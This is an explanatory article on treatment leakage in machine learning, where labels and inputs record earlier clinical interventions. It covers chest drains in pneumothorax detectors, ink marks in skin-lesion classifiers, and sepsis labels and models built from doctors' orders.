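# When training labels record earlier human interventions instead of the underlying condition

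## What does it mean for a label to record an intervention?

Detection and prediction models usually learn from records that people made while doing their jobs, often after those people had already acted on the case. A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is the standard example. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest, and the tube is clearly visible on X-rays they take afterwards. A model that learns from hospital X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" can therefore score well by finding the tube. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call the drain a "healthcare process variable", meaning that it is part of how the hospital treated the patient. For patients who have a drain, most of the danger has already passed.

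The general problem is treatment leakage, in which a model's performance depends on signs that someone has already acted on the case. The model therefore performs worse on cases where no one has acted.

### Condition, intervention, inputs and label

In supervised learning, a developer collects examples, each pairing inputs with an answer, and a training procedure adjusts the model so that its outputs match the answers as closely as possible on average. The inputs, X, are what the model sees, such as the pixels of an X-ray. The recorded label, Y, is the answer it is trained to reproduce. The condition, C, is the property the developer wants it to detect or predict, such as a collapsed lung. The intervention, A, is an earlier human action on the case, such as a treatment, a test order, a flag, or a removal.

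Training uses only X and Y, so if Y differs from C, the model learns Y. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes working systems trained on the cost of care to predict medical need, and on re-arrests to predict reoffending. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual training objective, average error over the training examples, does not distinguish clues in X about a patient's state from clues about a clinician's judgement.

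C affects X directly, since a collapsed lung changes the image. C also affects A, since a doctor who notices the collapse puts in a drain. A can then change X (the tube appears on the film), Y (somebody enters a diagnosis because of the treatment), and the later course of C (the lung re-expands). A also depends on everything the staff saw and knew that never reached the record. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a physician who has real-time test results that the model lacks.

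This last cause is why interventions predict so well. An order or a treatment reflects the judgement of an expert who had more information than the model does. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, separate data that clinicians create by deciding something (a non-routine test order, a prescription) from data that come from the patient's body (the result of the test). They cite a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts have better three-year survival, on average, than patients whose counts were normal but were measured at unusual hours. A test in the middle of the night usually means that a clinician was worried, and in that comparison the worry predicted survival better than the test result did.

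Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model scores nine X-rays, five of which show a collapsed lung. Four of those five also show a drain, which means the patient has already been treated, and they score 0.8 or more. The one without a drain scores 0.3. The four healthy X-rays score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. There are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of one collapsed and one healthy lung. The collapsed lung scores higher in all 16 pairs where it has a drain and in two of the four where it doesn't, so the AUROC is 18/20 = 0.9. For the untreated patient alone it is 2/4 = 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

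### Five routes into the data

1. The intervention leaves a visible trace in the inputs. A dermatologist draws an ink circle round a suspicious mole, and the circle is in the photograph.
2. The intervention defines the label. A data set dates each patient's infection from the first dose of antibiotics.
3. The intervention changes the outcome that later serves as the label. Pneumonia patients with asthma survive unusually often in hospital records, because hospitals send them straight to intensive care.
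4. The intervention decides which cases get a label at all. A court finds out whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants bail.
5. The label records the rater's habit of judging. A person who has to choose quickly between two chatbot answers picks the longer one.

Many medical images contain visible traces of intervention. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) lists chest tubes, ink circles, rulers beside skin lesions, and the text and measuring marks that staff add to ultrasound images. The label may still be correct in these cases. The traces are in the input, X, and a developer can in principle remove them.

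Removing variables from the input X does not fix a label defined by the intervention. Yang and colleagues make this point about surgical complications, which doctors grade by rules that partly depend on what they decided to investigate. It is legitimate to predict such a grade, but the grade does not show when the patient's condition first went wrong, and a model that reproduces it also reproduces the timing of the doctors' decisions.

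When treatment changes the outcome, the label is accurate (the asthma patients did survive), but it records what happens to people who get the treatment. When the intervention determines which cases get a label, the problem is usually called selective labels, meaning that labels exist, or can be trusted, only for cases on which an earlier decision-maker chose to act. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies this problem in patients after cardiac arrest and finds the same pattern in triage, where staff decide who gets the diagnostic tests that would supply the labels.

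The rater's habit is the example that fits least well, because nobody has acted on the case beforehand and the labelling is itself the human action. It matters because companies train language models on preference labels, records of which of two responses a rater preferred. A habit that many raters share shows up in those labels much as a hospital's routine shows up in its X-rays. How closely the two cases match is discussed later.

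Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of what they call target variable bias, and their list overlaps with this one. Their "outcome measurement error" covers both the label that an intervention defines and the rater's habit. Their "intervention effects" are changed outcomes, and they use "selective labels" in the usual sense. They also include selection bias and confounding, which concern why only some people received the intervention. Their list has no counterpart to the visible trace, because their framework is about faulty targets, and an X-ray can show a drain even when its label is correct.

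In practice, one intervention can affect the data by several of these routes. An antibiotic order, for example, can be one of a model's inputs, help define the infection date, and lead to treatment that prevents the death the model was meant to predict.

### Why a held-out test does not expose the fault

Developers check a model on a held-out test set, examples they set aside at random before training. This shows whether the model has memorised its training examples, but not whether it has learned to detect the intervention instead of the condition, because the test examples come from the same hospital and the drains appear in them too.

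*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) would pass the first test, so its results can't show which rule the network uses.

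Lin and colleagues found the same thing in real ultrasound images. They trained a model to outline organs, using 3,775 images from late pregnancy with a tenth held back for testing. With the text and measuring marks in place on the test images, the model's outlines of the fetal head scored 77 out of 100 for overlap with a doctor's. When the researchers painted out the marks, the score fell to 71. Painting over part of an image might itself lower the score somewhat, but recordings of examinations also suggest that the marks affected the model. Its outlines moved on a frozen picture where the only change was the sonographer adding marks. A tool that highlights organs during a live scan has to work before the sonographer adds those marks.

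So far the labels have been sound. When the intervention has shaped Y, the held-out test fails for a different reason, which is that its labels contain the same errors as the training labels. Guerdan and colleagues stress that good performance on held-out data is evidence about the proxy and cannot by itself establish anything about the target. They recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which one imagines a model that predicts Y perfectly and asks what worries remain. If Y is the time of the first antibiotic, the perfect model predicts exactly when a doctor will prescribe, but it misses an infection that no doctor suspects. With selective labels, the cases that nobody acted on are missing from both the training set and the test set.

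Splitting the data carefully does not solve the problem either. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, simulated 40 people with three measurements each and predictors that were mostly noise, and kept each person's measurements on the same side of every split, as good practice requires. The AUROC was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Adding one feature computed from the labels raised it to 0.92, with the splits unchanged. The simulation was deliberately extreme, but Korkmaz notes that in real health records, a procedure or medication code that follows from the diagnosis can leak the label in the same way.

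Testing a model at another hospital reveals some faults but not others. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) discusses the watermarks that hospitals print on X-rays. A watermark predicts COVID-19 if the hospital that prints it takes many COVID-19 patients, but it is useless elsewhere, so a test at a new hospital shows the fault immediately. Reliance on chest drains is harder to detect because doctors at the new hospital use them too, so the link between drain and label still holds. It breaks only when the model is used on patients at an earlier stage of care.

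### How it differs from random noise

All large data sets contain wrong labels, and models tolerate many of them. The reason is worth working through, because it fails for interventions.

Suppose a clerk flips one label in ten at random. If p is the chance that a case with inputs X has the condition, then the chance that its label is positive is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. A case with p = 0.8 has a 0.74 chance of a positive label, and a case with p = 0.2 has a 0.26 chance. Both chances are closer to one half than before, but their order is unchanged, as it would be for any error rate below one half. Given enough data, the model still ranks cases by their chance of having the condition.

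Suppose instead that the hospital records the condition in nine out of ten ill patients it has treated and one out of ten it has not, and that the treatment is visible in X. A treated patient with p = 0.2 then has a positive label with probability 0.18, while an untreated patient with p = 0.8 has one with probability 0.08, so the patient less likely to be ill is ranked higher. Collecting more records from this hospital won't correct the ranking, because they will only make the model's estimates of these label probabilities more precise.

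Bellamy and colleagues make the same distinction for features. An irrelevant feature may match the label by chance in a small sample, but a model stops using it as the data grow. The model keeps using a shortcut because the shortcut really is associated with the label in those data. The corresponding terms in measurement theory are reliability and validity, which Guerdan and colleagues liken to variance and bias. A thermometer with a shaky needle is unreliable, and one that always reads two degrees high is invalid. Averaging repeated readings corrects only the unreliability.

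### When learning the intervention is harmless

Sometimes the intervention is what the model is meant to predict. *Machine learning-based prediction of low-value care for hospitalized patients* describes a model that predicts when clinicians will order albumin, a blood protein given by infusion, in order to prompt them to reconsider at the right moment. Here C is the next A, so the model should learn clinicians' habits. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* goes further, with a framework that bases predictions on how clinicians document and monitor a patient, on the grounds that their behaviour sometimes changes long before the patient's measurements do.

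Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, defend the general practice of letting models use evidence of clinicians' decisions. They observe that a radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why, and they see no reason to forbid a model from inferring this from its inputs. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues are warier. They describe such a model as looking over the clinician's shoulder. They grant that this can be useful, but the model's accuracy then depends on what the clinicians have done so far. In one of their examples, a clinician orders a test for a grave illness and rules the illness out when the result is normal, but the model still reports a high risk because the test was ordered.

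The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since they suit different tasks. Which one applies depends on whether A will already have happened when the model runs. A hospital can use every trace of treatment it has to forecast how long its treated patients will stay, but not to find unnoticed collapsed lungs in a queue of unread X-rays, because the patients it is looking for lack those traces. An alarm based on signs of the bedside staff's concern is an intermediate case. It can inform a colleague elsewhere in the building, but it would stop working if the bedside staff began to wait for it before acting.

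### Neighbouring terms

Data leakage is the broadest of the related terms. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* uses it for a range of errors that make a model look better than it is, including failure to keep training and test data separate. Label leakage is narrower. It occurs when the inputs contain information about the label that would not be available, or would not be useful, when the model is used. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* gives the example of models that predict death in hospital from diagnostic codes, including the code for brain death, that the hospital finalises only after discharge.

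A ban on information from the future would exclude those codes, but not an antibiotic order entered an hour before the prediction. Writers disagree about whether that order is leakage. Yang and colleagues use the word only for timing errors and treat the order as a separate problem. *Label leakage unmasked* counts treatment decisions among the sources of label leakage. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that avoiding leakage takes more than a "no time machine" rule, and that some leakage is appropriate, depending on the use. The definition above follows the broader usage because it includes "or not be useful". Under that definition, the chest drain is both label leakage and treatment leakage, while the brain-death code is only label leakage because it records no earlier action on the patient.

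A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the condition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of the term. Geirhos and colleagues use it for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. Bellamy and colleagues define a shortcut relative to the places where people will use the model. By that definition, the drain would be a shortcut in a screening tool but possibly an ordinary predictor in a model used only on treated patients.

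"Treatment leakage" also has an older, separate meaning in causal inference from text, set out in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson, 2022). To estimate a treatment's effect, a researcher has to adjust for confounders, which influence both who gets the treatment and how they fare. If nobody measured a confounder, a text such as a health record or a policy document can stand in for it. The text leaks if it also reveals who received the treatment or, formally, if text and treatment remain dependent given the confounder. In the paper's simulation, the true effect was 5. Ignoring the confounder gave an estimate of −2.3, and adjusting for the leaking text made it worse, at −7.0. Removing the paragraphs that the treatment had influenced brought the estimate to 3.5, with a confidence interval that included the true value. *Regularizing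 Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (2026) still uses the term this way. Researchers in this setting know who received the treatment and want to measure its effect, whereas the developer of a detector wants to find the condition whether or not anyone has treated it.

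## Why does a collapsed-lung detector look for the chest drain?

A pneumothorax begins when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The trapped air presses on the lung, which collapses partly or completely. On an X-ray, the only sign may be a thin line marking the edge of the lung, with dark empty space beyond it. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal, but a large one can kill if untreated. A chest drain used to treat it stays in place while the lung re-expands, so X-rays taken during that time show the drain.

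Much of the evidence about detectors comes from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released in 2017. Software assigned the labels by searching the radiologists' reports for 14 findings, including pneumothorax. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, compared the labels with four sets of expert readings of the images and found no more than moderate agreement with three of the sets. A report can mention a pneumothorax that is hardly visible on the film, and in such an image the drain may be the clearest sign that the label is positive. The NIH did not label the drains, as *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) points out, so developers had no simple way to check whether a model depended on them.

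### Why training favours the drain

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little to reduce the error. In the simplest case, the model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, p. With the usual error measure, each image changes a feature's weight in proportion to (y − p) × x, where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, and x is the strength of the feature in that image. A weight therefore grows fastest when its feature is strong and appears in many positive images that the model still gets wrong.

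Suppose there are 100 positive images and 80 of them show a drain. The drain is easy to see, so its feature has strength 1 wherever it appears. The line of air is in all 100 images but is faint, so its feature has strength 0.2. Neither appears in the negative images. At the start, p is 0.5 for every image, so the total is 80 × 0.5 × 1 = 40 for the drain and 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 for the air. The drain's weight initially grows four times as fast, even though the air appears in more of the positive images.

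The imbalance then gets worse. Once the model gives the drained images a probability near 1, their error is close to zero, so they stop contributing. Only the 20 untreated patients still affect the weight for the air, contributing a total of 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2. The model can keep learning from them, but slowly, and developers commonly stop training when the score on a validation set stops improving. If most positives in that set also have drains, the score may level off before the model has learned much about the air.

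A real network also has to learn the features, which probably widens the difference. A drain looks much the same in every patient, while the line of air varies in place and length and can disappear when developers shrink the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that drains have a greater effect because they are easy to see as well as common, and note that radiologists often miss small untreated collapses. They saw something similar in X-rays of bones and joints, where a network had to separate normal from abnormal images. Implanted metal from earlier surgery made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the network detected it with an AUROC of 0.98. For degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%, the AUROC was 0.76, though its labels were also less reliable.

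### The audit of ChestX-ray14

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem by reviewing individual errors. They used an existing network that reproduced CheXNet, a well-known X-ray classifier, and a radiologist looked through the images it got wrong. The radiologist noticed that pneumothorax cases without drains were common among those the network had missed, and then relabelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they showed a drain.

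The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, close to the published result for CheXNet. It was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The network had evidently learned something besides the drain, since 0.77 is well above chance (0.5), but the overall score overstated how well it detected pneumothorax in untreated patients.

The researchers also reported that 80% of the positives had a drain, which doesn't fit their other figures. If both groups are compared with the same healthy images, the overall AUROC must be the average of the two groups' values, weighted by group size. With 80% drained, that average is 0.906, not 0.87. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues repeated the figures in a longer version published in 2020, without explaining the discrepancy. They added that at a setting where the network correctly cleared half the healthy images, it found 94% of all cases,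 99% of those with drains and 85% of those without. Those percentages imply that about 64% had drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, count 1,692 drained images among the 2,665 positives in the collection's official test set, or 63%. The 80% may be an error or may describe a different selection of images. The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't depend on the 80% figure, because a group's size doesn't affect the AUROC within it.

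Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.90 for drained cases and 0.60 for the rest. This gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks, because predictive value depends on group size. If a detector finds drained and undrained cases equally well, and drained cases are four times as numerous, it might find 88 drained cases and 22 undrained ones. With the same 10 false alarms counted against both groups, the predictive values would be 88/98 = 0.90 and 22/32 = 0.69, so most of the reported difference could arise without a shortcut.

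Finally, the researchers tested whether software could find the weak group without drain labels. They used k-means clustering to group the pneumothorax images by the network's internal representation of each one, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer. They then picked two clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. Some difference was likely, since the researchers chose the clusters by error rate and the network made more errors on undrained cases. But the clustering had no access to drain labels, so the network's representations of treated and untreated patients must have differed substantially. The same method found nothing useful in the bone and joint X-rays, where 29% of images in one cluster and 26% in the other had metal.

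### Why the untreated cases matter most

Developers mainly want to help patients without a drain, because those who have one are already out of most danger. Hospitals produce more X-rays than radiologists can read at once, and Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, describe using a detector to move the urgent ones to the front of the queue. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, searched 20,000 X-ray studies for collapses that the written reports failed to mention. They left out every study in which their software detected a tube, because a tube means that somebody already knows about the collapse. The system flagged 62 studies, and a radiologist confirmed a missed pneumothorax in nine of them.

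An average over all cases can be badly misleading about this use. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, 800 with drains and 200 without. Detector A relies mainly on the drain, and detector B relies mainly on the air around the lung.

| | Detector A finds | Detector B finds |
|---|---|---|
| 800 patients with drains | 760 (95%) | 680 (85%) |
| 200 patients without drains | 100 (50%) | 170 (85%) |
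| All 1,000 patients | 860 (86%) | 850 (85%) |

A buyer who sees only the bottom row will choose A. In the queue of unread X-rays, A misses half the patients who need help and B misses 15%. The developer could raise A's overall score to 89% by finding 792 of the drained patients instead of 760, but this would help nobody because those patients are already being treated.

In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon make the same point with an imagined cancer detector that finds 95% of all cancers, as human doctors do. If an aggressive type makes up 5% of cases, the detector could miss every case of it and still reach 95%, while the doctors' mistakes fall mostly on slow-growing tumours. They argue that regulators should ask for separate results on such groups, including patients with pneumothorax but no chest tube. This requires extra labels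 on the test set but no new kind of trial.

### Are drained cases simply easier?

The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network used the drain. Doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse than a small one, and a large one is easier to see, so a detector that relied only on trapped air might also do better on drained patients. However, a working drain removes the air, so an X-ray from the second day of treatment may show less of it than an untreated patient's X-ray.

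Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) test this objection most directly in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*. They used X-rays with the air outlined and divided the 2,379 positive images into quarters by the size of the outlined area. Tubes appeared in 77% of images in the smallest quarter and 71% in the largest, so the drained cases were not larger.

The researchers then tested eight large pretrained image models on only the smallest quarter. They first left each model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of it. Two of the models found about 96% of the cases when a tube was in the picture, but all eight did no better than guessing when there was no tube. Retraining the whole model helped, but the best result without a tube was still only 72%. When the models had to outline the air instead of reporting whether there was any, they did about equally badly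 with and without tubes. The best of them scored slightly lower on images with tubes (0.25 for overlap with the correct outline, against 0.31), so the air was no easier to see in drained patients. The outlines also make it unlikely that faulty labels extracted from reports explain the gap in detection.

Only 138 of the smallest collapses lacked a tube, and treated patients may differ in other visible ways, such as lying in bed for the X-ray. But a model that used the bed instead of the tube would have the same fault, because it would still depend on someone having treated the patient.

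The measured gap also depends on the healthy images (negatives) used in the comparison. Suppose a detector reports 1 if it sees a drain and 0 if it doesn't, and a share q of the negatives have drains. If ties count as half, the AUROC is 1 − q/2 for drained positives and (1 − q)/2 for undrained positives. With no drains among the negatives, these values are 1 and 0.5. With drains in 40% of the negatives, they are 0.8 and 0.3. But if a researcher compares drained positives only with drained negatives, and undrained positives only with undrained ones, both values are 0.5, so the gap disappears even though the detector is still useless. A small gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which negatives were used. This matters for the MedCLIP model that Pedersen's group tested, which had an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

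### Other detectors, and one without the gap

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with new models and used only negatives without drains in the test sets. They trained the models on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital whose labels also come from reports, and left images with drains in the training data. Each of the three test sets had 300 negatives and 300 positives. All the positives had drains in one set, none had them in another, and half had them in the third.

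With 24,000 training images, the AUROC was 0.85 for positives with drains, 0.77 for those without and, as expected, the average of the two, 0.81, for the mixture. Going from 4,000 to 24,000 images improved the results for both groups but only narrowed the gap from 0.10 to 0.08. The gap was about 0.16 on images from the NIH collection, which the networks had never seen. Since no negative had a drain, a model could score perfectly on the drained cases just by detecting the drain. The researchers also plotted the networks' internal representations and found that drained and undrained positives overlapped, so these networks were probably using signs of both the drain and the disease.

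Newer architectures have the same problem. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models that learn from images paired with text, and all six did worse on images without drains.

Some detectors show almost no gap. Graf and colleagues compared two published models with their own on images that radiologists had labelled. On cases without tubes, AUROC fell by 0.07 and 0.10 for the published models, but by only 0.01 for their own combination of three networks. One of the three, which examined only small patches at the top and bottom of the lungs, fell by 0.07 when tested alone. Only 39 positive cases had no tube, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

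In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues tested a commercial system, Annalise CXR. They predicted that it would do as well or better in several groups, including patients without drains, as in the whole test set, and counted a fall in AUROC of more than 0.05 as clinically important. Three specialist radiologists labelled the 2,557 test studies. The prediction held in every group. For ordinary pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 without drains. For tension pneumothorax, the most dangerous form, it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 without drains. A system that mostly detected drains could not have produced these results, because it would have done worse on patients without them.

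| Detector and test images | All cases | With drains | Without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet copy, NIH images (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CheXNet, radiologist-labelled images (Graf and colleagues) | 0.895 | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| Three combined networks, same images (Graf and colleagues) | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.948 |
| Trained and tested on CheXpert (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
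| Trained on CheXpert, tested on NIH images (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Annalise CXR, ordinary pneumothorax (Seah and colleagues) | 0.981 | not reported | 0.986 |

Seah and colleagues credit the system's training labels, which covered 124 findings, including drains. They think networks come to rely on drains partly because the usual labels don't mark drains as a separate finding. They point out that the largest fall, to 0.968, was for patients who were not upright, the only group they examined that the training labels did not cover. This is suggestive at best, since trapped air is also harder to see when a patient is lying down. They did not test a version trained without the extra labels, and relying on drains might have done little to improve a system this accurate.

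Nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner was one of the other two and declared no competing interest. The test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 65 of the ordinary pneumothoraces lacked a drain. Even so, the result is good evidence that a detector trained on hospital X-rays doesn't have to depend on the drain. You can't tell from a particular product's overall score whether it does.

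### Ink and rulers on the skin

The ink marks that dermatologists leave beside suspicious moles can mislead a classifier in a similar way. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) examines how violet surgical ink affected a melanoma classifier already approved for sale in Europe. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) reports that the ink raised the classifier's melanoma scores, so the classifier mistook harmless moles for cancer more often.

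The drain studies mostly measure how often a model misses collapsed lungs when there is no drain, while the ink study measures how often a model raises false alarms on harmless moles marked with ink. A model would make both errors if it treated a clinician's suspicion as part of the disease. A false alarm on a harmless mole may lead to an unnecessary operation.

Experiments on skin images can be better controlled than those on chest X-rays because a researcher can add a mark without changing the lesion. Physician's Weekly describes an experiment of this kind with rulers, or scale bars, which appear in many skin photographs. The researchers digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, of which 107 were harmless and 23 were melanomas. Because each lesion is compared with and without a scale bar, a change in the classifier's output cannot be due to the marked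 lesions being larger or more obvious.

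## Do sepsis models predict the illness or the doctor's suspicion?

Nobody can check a sepsis label the way a radiologist can check a "pneumothorax" label, by going back to the X-ray and looking for the air. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Most researchers now use the definition in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016). HealthManagement.org's *Sepsis 3 towards earlier recognition and management* explains that experts had to choose the criteria for this definition by judgement because no gold-standard test exists. A laboratory can grow bacteria from a patient's blood, but this takes days and doesn't show that the infection is causing the organ damage.

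Sepsis accounts for about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the intensive care doctor Tom Valley says that the symptoms are vague and doctors still miss many patients. Hospitals therefore want software that warns them early. But the records used to train and test it mostly show when a doctor began to suspect sepsis, which may be hours after the illness began.

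### How Sepsis-3 turns orders into a label

A developer with hundreds of thousands of hospital stays needs a rule that a computer can apply to each one. Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, evaluated such criteria for the new definition. Details vary between studies, but the computable version usually works like this:

1. Find every order for a culture (a test that tries to grow microbes from blood or another body fluid) and every order for antibiotics.
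2. Look for a culture and an antibiotic that are close together in time. If the culture came first, the antibiotic must follow within 72 hours. If the antibiotic came first, the culture must follow within 24 hours. The pair counts as "suspected infection", and its date is that of the earlier order.
3. Look for organ dysfunction, usually a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades how well six organ systems are working. The rise must fall between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.
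4. If the stay meets both conditions, label it as sepsis and record time zero, the moment at which the definition says the condition began.

Studies differ on the last step, setting time zero. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* (Kotter, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2025) uses the first of the two orders, so time zero is when a clinician acted. Other studies use the time when the patient had met all the criteria, or the time when the SOFA score rose.

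Suppose a patient's blood pressure starts to fall at 14:00. A doctor orders cultures at 15:00 and antibiotics at 16:00, so by Kotter's rule time zero is 15:00. If the same patient had been in a busier hospital where the doctor arrived at 21:00, time zero would be 21:00. An alarm at 18:00 would be three hours late in the first hospital and three hours early in the second, so the same model looks better where doctors are slower. If no doctor ever orders cultures or antibiotics, the patient is labeled as not having sepsis, and the alarm counts as false.

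The label can also depend on what doctors do after time zero. Kotter and colleagues required intravenous antibiotics on four out of seven days. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) used intensive care records from Berlin that contained no cultures, so it inferred suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. If a doctor stopped the drugs on the second day, the stay would not be labeled as sepsis. Only the 5,351 stays with at least three days of antibiotics could count as sepsis, and 4,134 of them (77%) did.

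Here the intervention defines the label, which is the second route described at the start. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that, as a result, their study could include only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics.

Two other definitions are common in the United States. SEP-1, which the government uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, combines signs of inflammation throughout the body and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, designed for public health statistics, requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied computable versions of all three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. They found 5,832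 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the Adult Sepsis Event and 2,366 under SEP-1.

### Epic's first model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of its inputs to score patients from 0 to 100. Those inputs included antibiotics, so the model could give a patient a higher score because a doctor had already started treatment.

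Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much its accuracy depended on such information. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They counted a case as sepsis if it met either of two definitions based on SEP-1 and the government's surveillance criteria, and did not use Sepsis-3.

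The model produced a new score every 20 minutes. The researchers gave each hospitalisation its highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was when a clinician first showed signs of having recognised the problem by ordering antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.) In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

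| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row has little to do with prediction, because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The last row is the relevant one for a doctor who hasn't yet noticed anything. Alerts at that stage were correct 5% of the time, which is about the share of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis, so they gave the doctor almost no information.

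Cutting off predictions at the first blood culture order alone reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while cutting them off at the first order for fluids reduced it only to 0.61. Kamran and colleagues suggest that blood cultures had the larger effect because doctors order them when they strongly suspect sepsis.

### How much of the fall is leakage?

An earlier cut-off makes the task harder, because the patient may be less ill and there is less information about them. At the first order suggesting treatment, the median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 therefore can't be attributed entirely to the model having copied doctors.

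Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used no clinicians' orders. Its inputs were vital signs (such as pulse and temperature), nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. If earlier and sparser data hurt both models equally, leakage explains only the remaining 0.06, or two-fifths of the drop for Epic's model.

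The subtraction is rough, and 0.06 could be too high or too low. Epic's model may have lost more information than the comparison model, which never used orders, and in that case 0.06 is too high. But the comparison model was not completely independent of clinicians, because fluids change a patient's blood pressure and a worried nurse may take measurements more often. Some of its own fall could therefore be leakage, which would make 0.06 too low.

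The researchers divided the sepsis cases into five groups by how many orders were available when treatment began. In every group, Epic's model did worse before the first order than before the criteria were met, but the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose. This also suggests that the amount of data explains part of the fall in performance.

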